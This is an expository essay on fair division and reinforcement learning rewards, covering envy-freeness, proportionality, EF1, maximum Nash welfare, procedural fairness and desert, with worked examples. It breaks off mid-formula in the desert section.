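# Comparative and procedural fairness that individual outcomes do not determine, and whether reward can encode it

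## Individual outcomes, rewards and four kinds of fairness

Fair division is the study of how to share scarce resources among people who may want different things. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists work on cases such as course seats, offices and public housing. A common way to judge a division is to combine measures of how well each person does into a single score. Many ordinary complaints about unfairness do not fit this approach. People object that someone else got a better share, that their own was too small, that an employer paid an idle worker as much as a hard-working one, or that an official decided before hearing their case. Each person can do equally well under two divisions that differ in these respects.

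The gap matters in practice for reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers therefore have to express their aims as a number. Whether the reward can encode comparative and procedural demands depends largely on which facts the designers use to calculate it.

### Dividing goods among people

Suppose an agent must divide a set of goods, G, among n people. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) sets out the standard setting. An allocation (A_1, ..., A_n) gives every good to exactly one person, and A_i is the bundle person i receives. Each person has a utility function that assigns a number to every possible bundle. The functions are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of what its goods are worth singly. Person i's individual outcome is u_i(A_i), or u_i for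 short, which measures how well that person does from the bundle. The list (u_1, ..., u_n) is the utility vector.

A welfarist rule picks the allocation that maximises some function of the utility vector and looks at nothing else. Three such functions recur in the literature:

- the sum, u_1 + ... + u_n, which utilitarians favour;
- the minimum, min(u_1, ..., u_n), which is the utility of the worst-off person;
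- Nash welfare, u_1 × ... × u_n, the product.

*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) treats both the sum and the product of utilities as additive rules, which add up some increasing function of each person's utility. The function is the utility itself for the sum and the logarithm of utility for the product, which is called Nash welfare.

An example shows how the three differ. Ann, Ben and Cal are to share a bicycle, a lamp, a radio, a chair and a table. Ann values the bicycle at 3, the lamp and the radio at 2 each, and the chair and the table at 0. Ben and Cal both value the bicycle at 0 and each of the other four items at 1.

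| Allocation | Utility vector (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Sum | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed split: Ann bicycle; Ben lamp and chair; Cal radio and table | (3, 2, 2) | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Lopsided split: Ann bicycle; Ben lamp and radio; Cal chair and table | (3, 2, 2) | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Ann-heavy split: Ann bicycle, lamp and radio; Ben chair; Cal table | (7, 1, 1) | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The sum of utilities is higher under the Ann-heavy split, because Ann gets more out of the lamp and the radio than anyone else would. The minimum and Nash welfare are higher when Ben and Cal get two things each. No welfarist rule can distinguish the mixed split from the lopsided one, because their utility vectors are the same.

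Much of twentieth-century welfare economics worked within this frame. Suzumura (2016), in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism*, traces the line from Arthur Pigou to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. Economists usually write Pigou's programme as maximising u_1(x) + ... + u_n(x) over the feasible social arrangements x. Bergson and Samuelson replaced the sum with a general function f(u_1(x), ..., u_n(x)). Between Pigou's work and theirs, Lionel Robbins denied in the 1930s that comparisons of one person's utility with another's could be objectively valid. His objection affects the three rules differently. Doubling all of Ann's numbers can change which allocation has the highest sum or the highest minimum, but it doubles the Nash welfare of every allocation and so leaves that ranking unchanged.

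### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models a sequence of allocation decisions as a Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at a given moment, an action a is something the agent can do in that state, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ given s and a. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The state lists the current price, each neighbourhood's demand and whether the plant is meeting it. The plant can raise or lower the price and can cut off any set of neighbourhoods. Its reward reflects the cost of interruptions, of overcharging and of storing surplus power.

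The remaining vocabulary takes one formula each, in notation close to that of Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*:

- A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random: π(a | s) is the probability of doing a in state s.
- A trajectory, or history, is the full record of one run: ξ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ...).
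- A Markov reward depends only on the latest step: R(s, a, s′).
- The return of a trajectory adds these rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later ones count for less: G(ξ) = R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + γR(s_1, a_1, s_2) + γ²R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + ...
- The expected return of a policy averages over the trajectories it may produce: J(π) = E[G(ξ)].
- A history-based reward scores the run as a whole, by any function f of the trajectory, and the agent maximises J(π) = E[f(ξ)].

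Subramani and colleagues also consider more permissive objectives, up to an arbitrary function J(π) of the whole policy. Such an objective need not be an average of scores for single runs. They suspect that nobody can optimise objectives in the most expressive formalisms in general, which is one reason practitioners mostly use Markov rewards.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) defines a process in which each of n people has a separate reward function, R_1, ..., R_n. Every run therefore yields n returns, which can serve as the individual outcomes u_1, ..., u_n. The paper also uses a "status function" to compute each person's standing from the whole history. A second function combines the standings into a fairness score for the run, and the policy's score is the average over runs, which makes it a history-based objective in the terms above.

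### Envy, shares, desert and procedure

An allocation is envy-free when nobody values another person's bundle above their own: u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j) for every pair i and j. The mixed split is envy-free. The lopsided split is not, because Ann values her bicycle at 3 and Ben's lamp and radio at 4. Ann's own utility is 3 in both splits, so checking for envy requires knowing who holds what and how Ann would value it.

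Proportionality requires that each person get at least 1/n of the value they place on everything to be divided: u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(G)/n. Ann values the five things at 7 in total, so her threshold is 7/3, and the bicycle alone meets it. Checking proportionality requires knowing each person's utility and how much they value the whole, but not what other people hold. A utility of 3 is enough when the whole is worth 7, but would not be if the whole were worth 12.

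Neither envy-freeness nor proportionality can always be achieved. If there are fewer goods than people and everyone wants every good, someone gets nothing, and so envies others and falls short of a proportional share. Researchers therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), which requires that any envy one person feels toward another would disappear if some single good were removed from the other's bundle. The lopsided split is EF1 because Ann would prefer her bicycle to what Ben had left if either his lamp or his radio were removed.

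A person deserves something because of a fact about them, such as their effort or contribution, which philosophers call the desert base. Desert depends on the past, so an allocator who wants to respect it needs a record of past conduct. Desert and rights overlap but are not the same. The essay *Distributive Justice* points out that "due" can mean either what a person can claim by right or what they morally deserve. It also distinguishes fairness as giving people all they are due from comparative fairness, which requires only that everyone get the same proportion of what they are due.

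Procedural legitimacy concerns how a decision was made, for instance whether the decider followed rules that people could know in advance and heard those affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on justice distinguishes procedural from substantive justice, and comparative from non-comparative justice. Judging procedural legitimacy requires information about the decision process, which may include what the decider would have done had the facts been different.

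### A test by matching inputs

An objective represents a notion of fairness if it ranks allocations or policies exactly as the notion does. It cannot do this if two cases agree on every input it may use but differ in fairness, because a function gives equal values for equal inputs. This test applies whatever the function's shape and however much data went into learning it. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cal, the mixed and lopsided splits have the same utility vector but differ in envy, so no function of the utility vector represents envy-freeness.

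Procedural fairness gives a starker example. A housing office has one flat and two applicants, Mara and Jon, who would benefit from it equally. In one town, the office has a published rule that the flat goes to whoever has waited longest, and it awards the flat to Mara, who has waited nine years to Jon's four. In another town with identical applicants, an official gives Mara the flat as a favour to her brother, and Jon never learns why he lost. If the flat is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the outcomes for Mara and Jon are (1, 0) in both towns. The two awards are therefore equally good under every welfarist rule, although most people would say that only the first was fair.

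A reward computed from the final state, in which Mara has the flat and Jon is still on the list, also scores the towns alike unless the state records the grounds for the award. A history-based reward can score them differently, because one town's history contains a check of the waiting list and the other's contains a telephone call from a brother. But suppose the corrupt official also checks the list, finds Mara at the top and awards her the flat, having meant to do so whatever the list showed. The two histories then match step for step. The offices differ only in what they would have done had Jon waited longer, which is a fact about their policies. A history-based reward could still distinguish the corrupt policy if Jon is at the top of the list in some runs, because the official passes him over in those runs. If he is never at the top, the two policies produce the same histories with the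 same probabilities, so their expected scores are equal.

Matching inputs prove that an objective cannot represent a notion of fairness, but differing inputs don't prove that it can, because the objective's form may be too rigid to use the difference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

### Three meanings of "outcome"

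Each wider set of inputs in the housing case also changed what counts as the outcome. "Outcome" can mean a person's welfare, the whole end state, or the entire history. The claim that outcomes determine fairness is strong if "outcome" means welfare, but rather weak if it means history, because the telephone call is then part of the outcome. Much of the disagreement about whether outcomes settle fairness arises because people use the word differently, even though they would describe the two towns in the same way.

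Amartya Sen uses the term "welfarism" for the view that one can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely by the utilities in it. His definition in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford, covers both the utilitarian sum and the worst-off rule. He noted that people often attribute the worst-off rule to John Rawls, who measured advantage by "primary social goods" such as liberties and income rather than by utility. Suzumura shows that doubts about welfarism are older than Sen's lecture, since John Hicks, a founder of the "new" welfare economics, abandoned the welfarist basis of the subject in the late 1950s.

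Sen argued against welfarism with cases where it plainly leaves out relevant information. A woman who does the same job as the men beside her has a claim to the same pay. Her claim rests on the work being the same and, as Sen puts it, not primarily on her being less well off than they are. An exploited worker's complaint is likewise based on what that worker produced. One could reply that such claims are useful rules of thumb that raise welfare in the long run, but Sen found it hard to believe that this is all they are. The reply also explains only why a welfarist might adopt the rule of equal pay, and doesn't address the case where breaking the rule would not reduce welfare.

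Rejecting welfarism does not require rejecting outcomes in the broader senses. Sen's *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1979) criticised utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, the view that the goodness of the resulting states of affairs should decide what to do. A consequentialist can include far more than utilities in the description of a state, though it is unclear how much they can include before the claim that outcomes decide becomes empty.

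### Ranking fairly, choosing fairly and obeying a rule

An objective that doesn't represent a fairness notion can still have a fair maximum, meaning that the allocation it ranks highest satisfies the notion. In an old example from Sen's lecture, a fixed income is divided between two people who get the same, diminishing, utility from it, and an equal split maximizes the utilitarian sum. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since the sum doesn't measure equality. If one of them is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income, the equal split no longer maximizes the sum. With utilities of √x and ½√x and 100 units to divide, the sum is greatest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other 80.

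Nash welfare has a stronger connection to fairness. If utilities are additive and some allocation gives everyone something they value, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare is envy-free up to one good (EF1). Celine, Suksompong and Teh showed that no other welfarist rule with a continuous, strictly increasing function guarantees even that envy disappears after k goods are removed, for any fixed k. That result covers all possible utilities. When utilities are whole numbers, Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) found in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* that several other rules also guarantee EF1.

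Even so, Nash welfare does not rank allocations by envy. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cal, it reaches its maximum of 12 at six allocations. In all six, Ann has the bicycle, and Ben and Cal have two each of the other four things, in any combination. Four of these allocations are envy-free. In the other two, one man has both the lamp and the radio, and Ann envies him. The rule allows any of the six. If the agent can also throw everything away and does so, nobody envies anybody, but Nash welfare is zero, its minimum.

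How much this matters depends on how close the agent comes to the maximum. Subramani and colleagues judge objectives by how they rank all policies, partly because training often cannot find the best one. When an agent doesn't reach the maximum, the objective's ranking of imperfect policies guides it, and a guarantee about the maximum doesn't cover that ranking.

Designers can also impose fairness from outside the objective. They define a set F of permitted policies and have the agent maximise J(π) only within F. Nashed and colleagues cite work that does this with constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises reward subject to explicit limits. The housing office could pursue low vacancy rates or quick decisions, so long as it gave the flat to the person at the top of the published list. Designers then don't need an objective that ranks the favour below the honest award,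 because no permitted policy grants favours. But to identify which policies belong in F, they still need the same facts about the list, the telephone call and the official's intentions that the utility vector left out.

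## Envy-freeness and proportional shares

Unlike proportionality, envy-freeness depends on what other people hold. This difference largely determines which of the two a function of people's own utilities can express.

### Where the two notions came from

Proportional division is the older of the two notions. During the Second World War, three Polish mathematicians, Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach, began thinking about fair division. *Knaster*, a page in the online history of mathematics MacTutor, illustrates the difficulty with an inheritance in which parents can leave three children equal shares of money but nobody can cut the family home into three. Steinhaus introduced the general problem in 1948, and mathematicians usually describe it as cutting a cake. Each of n people has a measure μ_i that assigns a value to every piece and 1 to the whole cake. A division that gives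 each person i a piece S_i is proportional if μ_i(S_i) ≥ 1/n for every i.

A simple method for two people is for one to cut and the other to choose. *Cutting a cake for infinitely many guests* (2021) traces it to the Bible, where Abraham divides Canaan into two parts that he values equally and Lot takes the part he prefers. Steinhaus challenged Banach and Knaster to find a method for any number of people, and they developed the "last diminisher" procedure. The first person marks off a piece worth exactly 1/n to them. Each of the others in turn may trim it to 1/n by their own measure if they think it is worth more. The last person to trim the piece takes it and leaves, or the first person does if nobody trimmed. The others then repeat the procedure with the rest of the cake. Everyone who stays thinks the departing piece was worth at most 1/n, so they think enough remains for each of them to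 get 1/n.

Someone who leaves the division early with a proportional share may still envy a person who stays. Suppose Ann leaves with a piece she values at a third of the cake, and Ben and Cat then divide the rest into a piece she values at a half and one she values at a sixth. Ann has her proportional share but would prefer the piece she values at a half.

Under the modern definition, an allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another's bundle to their own. The economist Duncan Foley proposed envy-freeness in 1967, although Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* notes that Jan Tinbergen had discussed the same test in 1953, having developed it in conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Foley's test was whether anyone would be willing to change with someone else. The economist Rodrigo Velez points out that this reduces to the modern definition only if people don't care what others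 have. If Ann minds how much Ben owns, swapping bundles with him is different from receiving a copy of his. Most of the literature assumes that people have no such concerns.

Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair if it was both envy-free and efficient. An allocation is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Varian considered this a minimal requirement because it depends only on people's preferences and the goods available. It ignores, for example, whether one person has a stronger claim than another. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin nevertheless relied heavily on the idea when he set out his ideal of equality of resources in 1981.

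In this literature, Ann envies Ben if she assigns a higher number to his bundle than to hers, whatever she feels about it. Both numbers are Ann's, so nobody has to compare her utility with Ben's. Doubling all her numbers changes neither whether she envies him nor whether she has a proportional share. Robbins's objection to comparing utilities between people therefore applies to neither envy-freeness nor proportionality.

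### Equal utilities and unequal envy

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat value five goods as follows.

| | a | b1 | b2 | c1 | c2 | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Cat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Ann gets item a in both splits. In the paired split, Ben gets b1 and b2, and Cat gets c1 and c2. Ann values all three bundles at 4, and nobody envies anyone. In the crossed split, Ben gets b1 and c1, and Cat gets b2 and c2. Ann values Ben's bundle at 6 and her own at 4, so she envies him. The utility vector is (4, 6, 6) in both splits, so any function of it gives them the same value.

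Giving the function each person's total value for all the goods doesn't help. All three totals are 12, so a function of the three utilities and the three totals still gives both splits the same score. Several other tests also don't distinguish the splits. Both are proportional, since everyone gets at least 12/3 = 4, and both reach the highest possible Nash welfare, 4 × 6 × 6 = 144. Both are also envy-free up to one good (EF1), because Ben's bundle in the crossed split is worth only 3 to Ann without b1.

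The missing fact is how much Ann values Ben's bundle. This isn't anyone's individual outcome, because Ann doesn't hold the bundle and Ben, who does, doesn't share her tastes. A full check for envy among n people uses n² numbers, u_i(A_j) for every i and j, while a welfarist rule uses only n.

A reward can use those numbers if designers supply them. Suppose that in a one-off division, the final state records who holds what and the reward function includes everyone's valuations. The reward could then be minus the largest value of u_i(A_j) − u_i(A_i) over all pairs (i, j), including i = j. This is 0 if nobody envies anybody and negative otherwise. Because this reward is Markov, the example counts against welfarist objectives but not against rewards on states. It leaves open how to obtain the valuations in a running system.

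A welfarist might reply that Ann loses nothing in the crossed split, because she gets the same good and values it the same. Ben and Cat are also equally happy in both splits, so a designer could at least use envy to break the tie and choose the paired split without making anyone worse off. The conflict is sharper if Ben values b1 and c1 at 4 each and b2 and c2 at 2 each, while Cat has the opposite values. The paired split still gives (4, 6, 6) without envy. The crossed split now gives (4, 8, 8), and Ann still envies Ben. Every function that rises with each person's utility ranks the crossed split higher. Anyone who prefers the paired split has to accept that Ben and Cat each lose 2 while Ann's utility stays at 4.

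### When a threshold on one's own utility is enough

Proportionality is easier to express. Once the designer knows each person's value for the whole, proportionality is a threshold on each person's own utility. A function that equals 1 when everyone meets their threshold and 0 otherwise represents the requirement exactly. A graded alternative is the smallest of the fractions u_i(A_i)/u_i(G). If a proportional allocation exists, any allocation that maximises this smallest fraction is proportional.

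If utilities are additive and every good is allocated, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Ann's values for the n bundles add up to u(G), her value for all the goods, so their average is u(G)/n. If she envies no one, her own bundle is worth at least that average to her. With three people the converse fails. In the crossed split, Ann values the bundles at 4, 6 and 2, so she gets her proportional share of 4 but envies Ben, whose bundle she values at 6.

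With two people, proportionality also implies envy-freeness. If Ann's bundle is worth at least half of the total to her, Ben's is worth at most half to her, so she doesn't envy him. The two criteria are therefore equivalent, and envy-freeness, like proportionality, is a threshold on each person's own utility. The five-good example has no two-person version under these conditions.

An envy-free division can fail to give people proportional shares if goods are thrown away or are worth more together than separately. If an allocator throws everything away, nobody envies anyone, but nobody gets a share. Or suppose Ann and Ben each value a pair of shoes at 1 and a single shoe at nothing. If they get one shoe each, neither envies the other, but both get a value of 0 instead of their proportional share of 1/2.

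When utilities are not all additive, two divisions can differ in envy even if each person is equally well off under both, and this can happen with only two people. Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten loaves and ten bottles. Ann's utility is her number of loaves times her number of bottles, and Ben's is his number of loaves plus twice his number of bottles.

| Ann's bundle | Ben's bundle | Utilities (Ann, Ben) | Ann's value for Ben's bundle |
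|---|---|---|---|
| 8 loaves, 2 bottles | 2 loaves, 8 bottles | (16, 18) | 16 |
| 4 loaves, 4 bottles | 6 loaves, 6 bottles | (16, 18) | 36 |

Ann envies Ben only in the second division. *Fair Allocation Rules* diagrams a two-person case of this kind. Thomson observes that nearly all the commonly discussed solutions satisfy Pareto-indifference, which means that if a solution selects one allocation, it also selects every other allocation that leaves each person just as well off as the first. The solution that selects the efficient and envy-free allocations violates this condition.

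### Envy up to one good

Formally, an allocation is EF1 if, for every pair i and j where j's bundle A_j is not empty, removing some good g from A_j ensures that u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j \ {g}). Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, trace the idea to Lipton and colleagues.

With additive utilities, people can achieve EF1 by taking turns in a fixed order, each picking their favourite remaining good, until nothing is left. If we count rounds from Ann's first pick, she picks before the others in every round and likes her pick at least as much as each of theirs. She can therefore envy Ben only because of a good he took before her first turn, and he took at most one. The fairness comes from the fixed procedure, which doesn't maximise any objective. The procedure can be wasteful, because everyone ends up with nearly the same number of goods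 even when two people would both gain by exchanging one good for several.

Combining EF1 with efficiency is harder. Suppose Ann and Ben share eight identical tickets, each worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben. The sum of their utilities is highest when Ben gets all eight. The lower of their utilities is highest when Ann gets six tickets and Ben gets two, which gives each a utility of 6. Ben would then still envy Ann if one of her tickets were removed, or even three. Nash welfare, the product of their utilities, is highest when each gets four.

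A defender of the worst-off rule could say that the division into six and two is fair because it leaves Ann and Ben equally well off. This is a good reply if the numbers measure welfare on a common scale. But if Ben merely reports his preferences in larger numbers, he loses two tickets because of his choice of units. EF1 gives the same result in both cases, which is an advantage when nobody can compare their welfare but a limitation when somebody can.

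### What maximising Nash welfare guarantees

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, with additive utilities, every allocation that maximises Nash welfare is both EF1 and efficient. If everyone gets something they value, efficiency follows immediately, because making one person better off at nobody's expense would raise the product of utilities. They prove EF1 by showing that if person i would still envy person j no matter which one good was removed from j's bundle, moving a good from j to i would raise the product.

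The good to move, g, is the one in j's bundle that costs j least for each unit of value it brings to i. In other words, among the goods that i values, g has the smallest ratio u_j(g)/u_i(g). The smallest ratio can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so

u_j(g)/u_i(g) ≤ u_j(A_j)/u_i(A_j).

Since i's envy survives the removal of g,

u_i(A_i) + u_i(g) < u_i(A_j).

Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives

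[1 − u_j(g)/u_j(A_j)] × [1 + u_i(g)/u_i(A_i)] > 1.

The left side is the factor by which the move would change Nash welfare. It exceeds 1, so the original allocation wasn't a maximum.

If no allocation gives everyone something they value, every product is zero and the rule needs a tie-break. Caragiannis and colleagues first find a largest group of people who can all get something they value in the same allocation, then maximise the product within that group.

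Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, soon put the result to use. The site asks each user to spread 1,000 points over the goods. In January 2016, one of four brothers dividing a furniture inheritance wrote to ask about a strange division in the site's demonstration. Three people had each put 200 points on each of five goods, and the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. A proportional share would be 333 points, which not everyone can get because that takes two goods each. The site therefore fell back on the maximin share, which is the value a person could secure by dividing the goods into as many bundles as there are people and taking the one they liked least. Here it is 200 points, so a division into 3, 1 and 1 satisfies it. Nash welfare is higher at 2, 2 and 1, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit adopted the Nash rule in May 2016.

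The maximin share is another threshold on a person's own utility, and maximising Nash welfare guarantees only a fraction of it. With three people, the rule guarantees each person half of their share. Caragiannis and colleagues found that, on 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit, it gave everyone their full share more than 95% of the time and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it.

The rule also does not always select an envy-free allocation when one exists. In the variant of the five-good example where Ben and Cat have opposite tastes, only the crossed split maximizes Nash welfare, at 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, and Ann envies Ben. If Ann gets b1 as well as a, and Ben keeps only c1, the utilities become (7, 4, 8). This allocation is efficient and envy-free, but its Nash welfare is only 224.

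### Why other welfarist rules fall short

*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* shows that the Nash rule, which maximises the product of people's utilities, is the only additive welfarist rule that guarantees EF1, even when there are only two people. An additive welfarist rule applies an increasing function f to each person's utility and maximises the sum. If a person already has k identical goods worth x each, one more raises the sum by f((k+1)x) − f(kx). Unless this gain is the same for every x, the rule can favour one person over another because of the scale of their valuations. For the logarithm, the gain is ln((k+1)/k), whatever x is. The proof shows that only the logarithm has this property, up to rescaling and adding a constant, and maximising the sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product.

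Suksompong's proof assumed that f was differentiable. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extended the result to all welfarist rules, additive or not, and assumed only that the function is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive. The function must be strictly increasing there because a constant function ranks all allocations equally, so a rule based on it could pick an EF1 allocation by luck.

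These results left open whether another rule could guarantee a weaker property. An allocation is envy-free up to k goods (EFk) if removing at most k goods from the envied bundle would eliminate any envy. It is proportional up to k goods (PROPk) if each person would reach u_i(G)/n with at most k more goods. EFk implies PROPk. In 2026 Celine, Suksompong and Teh proved that, for any fixed number of people n ≥ 2 and fixed k ≥ 1, maximising Nash welfare is the only welfarist rule that guarantees either property.

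The theorem makes four assumptions. Utilities are additive and can be any non-negative real numbers. Some allocation gives everyone positive utility. The welfare function f never falls when someone's utility rises, and it is continuous and strictly increasing wherever all utilities are positive. Finally, the function must work for every set of valuations with n people. The proof needs only identical goods, and it has four steps:

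1. Take any positive utilities x_1, ..., x_n and create nL identical goods, each worth x_i/L to person i. An equal split gives each person L goods, and so a utility of x_i. PROPk requires everyone to get at least L − k goods, which leaves at most L + (n−1)k for any one person. As L grows, k becomes negligible and the utilities approach (x_1, ..., x_n).
2. The rule could have divided the goods in other proportions. With enough goods, it could come as close as one likes to any positive vector (y_1, ..., y_n) for which y_1/x_1 + ... + y_n/x_n = n. Since it chose the nearly equal split, and f is continuous, f(x) ≥ f(y) for all such y.
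3. One such y multiplies the first utility by 1 + ε and the second by 1 − ε, so this change can't raise f. Repeat it S times with ε = s/S. As S grows, the first utility approaches e^s times its starting value and the second approaches e^(−s) times its own. Hence multiplying one utility by any positive number and dividing another by the same number can't raise f. It can't lower f either, since the reverse change would then raise it.
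4. Such changes can turn any positive vector into any other with the same product. So f depends only on the product, and it rises with the product because it is strictly increasing.

The paper also shows that any vector containing a zero must rank below every vector without one. Together these facts mean the rule picks exactly the allocations that maximise Nash welfare.

Other rules can fail badly in the ticket example. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of the square roots of utilities, which favours equality more than the plain sum does. If each ticket is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, Ben gets three times as many as Ann. They get two and six of eight tickets, or 200 and 600 of 800. In the second case, Ann is 200 tickets short of a proportional share and would envy Ben until he lost 400. The gap grows without limit as tickets are added, so no fixed k can bound it.

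### Limits of the uniqueness results

The uniqueness result holds only if utilities can be any real numbers. When utilities must be whole numbers, other rules also guarantee EF1. One of them maximises harmonic welfare, which replaces the logarithm of u with 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/u. The natural extension of this function to fractions is almost a straight line when u is small, so the rule behaves like maximising the plain sum of utilities and no longer guarantees EF1. This problem does not arise with whole-number utilities, the only kind Spliddit accepts.

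Celine, Suksompong and Yuen give a case where the harmonic rule arguably does better than Nash welfare. With ten people and ten goods, only one allocation gives everyone something, and Nash welfare selects it. One person gets a utility of 10 and the other nine get 1 each. The harmonic rule gives one person nothing, seven people 9 each and two people 10 each. Both allocations are EF1, so EF1 can't be used to decide whether it is fair to take one person's only unit of utility so that eight others can have far more.

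Putting everyone on the same scale partly weakens the case for the product. If all goods are identical and everyone assigns the same value to the whole, an additive rule guarantees EF1 with any strictly concave f (one whose gains shrink as utility grows, like the square root). The paper infers that Nash welfare is special because its choices don't depend on the units of utility. But when goods differ and there are three or more people, Nash welfare is again the only additive rule that guarantees EF1, even if everyone assigns the same value to the whole.

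The theorems also don't cover procedures outside the welfarist family. The draft achieves EF1 without any welfare function. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, describe an algorithm that achieves both EF1 and efficiency. They wanted a faster method than maximising Nash welfare, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Caragiannis and colleagues could still find the maximum for 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds on the kind of input Spliddit uses.

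An agent that only comes near the maximum Nash welfare loses the guarantee of EF1. If Ann and Ben share 100 identical tickets, Nash welfare is highest at 50 each. Giving Ann 45 and Ben 55 achieves 99% of the maximum, since 45 × 55 = 2,475 and 50 × 50 = 2,500. But Ann would envy Ben until ten tickets were removed from his share, and EF1 allows the removal of only one. A reinforcement learner that scored 99% on this objective might look well trained and still fail EF1 by a wide margin.

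### Goods that can be split

When people can divide each good into fractions and the value of a fraction is proportional to its size, maximising Nash welfare yields full envy-freeness, which is stronger than EF1. The allocations that maximise Nash welfare are then exactly those of a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. In this imagined market, everyone gets the same budget in an artificial currency and buys the bundle they like best, at prices where everything sells. Nobody envies anybody, because each person could have afforded anyone else's bundle and chose their own.

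In the original five-good example, suppose each person has a budget of 1. The price of a is 3/4 and each of the other goods costs 9/16, so the prices add up to the total budget of 3. Ann buys a and spends her remaining 1/4 on 4/9 of b1 or c1. Her utility is 4 + 3 × 4/9 = 16/3. Ben and Cat each buy 16/9 units of the other goods, which also gives them 16/3. The Nash welfare is about 152, compared with 144 when the goods stay whole. Ann no longer envies Ben, however he and Cat divide what is left, because anything he can buy for 1 is worth at most 16/3 to her.

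Even so, Nash welfare doesn't represent envy-freeness for divisible goods. The paired and crossed splits are still possible and still score 144 each, but Ann envies Ben in only one of them.

The market solution is also less helpful for burdens such as chores or night shifts. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, found that when goods are divided using equal incomes, each person's utility is the same in every possible solution, but burdens routinely have many equal-income divisions that affect people's welfare very differently. An agent assigning shifts would need some further reason to choose among them.

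## Desert and claims of unequal strength

Envy-freeness and proportional shares both treat everyone's claim as equally strong. If three colleagues split a bonus equally, each gets a third and nobody envies anyone else's share. But one of them may have done most of the work, and could then object that an equal split ignores desert.

### What makes someone deserving

Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation among three things. The formula in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "S deserves M in virtue of B". For example, a student (S) deserves a high grade (M) in virtue of excellent work (B), and B is called the desert base. *Desert is a dyadic relation* argues instead that desert relates only the person and the thing deserved, and that the base grounds this relation. On either account, an allocator has to identify the base.

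Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on a rule or institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a rich man who leaves everything to a cruel grandchild and nothing to a kind one. The cruel grandchild is legally entitled to the money but doesn't deserve it. Conversely, an athlete who has trained for years may deserve a chance to compete even if the organisers cancel the event and no rule gives her a claim against them. In the earlier housing case, the published rule entitled Mara to the flat after nine years on the list, but that doesn't settle whether waiting makes anyone deserve a flat.

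People often agree that someone deserves something but disagree about why. Suppose an employee works hard, produces a lot, is loyal and needs money because of illness in the family. Any of these facts could be the basis for deserving a raise, and each would support a different raise for a coworker. Some philosophers require that people be responsible for the basis on which they deserve something. But diners poisoned by a careless restaurant seem to deserve compensation, even though they aren't responsible for having been poisoned. A more widely held principle is that people don't deserve something until they have the basis for deserving it. This would rule out punishing someone for a future crime, and it would count against an allocator that paid bonuses for predicted performance.

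### Desert as a sum over people

Noncomparative desert concerns whether each person gets what they deserve, regardless of what anyone else gets. *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan, 2005), a lecture later expanded into a book, begins with the example of a factory explosion. Amos and Boris are in equal pain, and there is one dose of painkiller. If Boris's negligence caused the explosion, most people would give the dose to Amos.

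A simple way to express this is to give less weight to a person's gains the more they are at fault. Suppose Larry's weight is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.6 because he is more to blame. Helping Larry by 10 units then counts for 8 and helping Tom by 15 counts for 9, so it is better to help Tom. Under this weighting, the less culpable person gets some priority, but a small difference in fault does not override a large difference in benefit.

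Weights stop working for anyone who thinks that very wicked people deserve to suffer. A negative weight would make their suffering good, but it would also make more suffering better without limit. Kagan therefore replaces the weight with a peak. Each person i has a level of well-being d_i that they deserve, and the value of their situation falls as they move away from it in either direction. The value of an allocation is then

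g(u_1, d_1) + ... + g(u_n, d_n),

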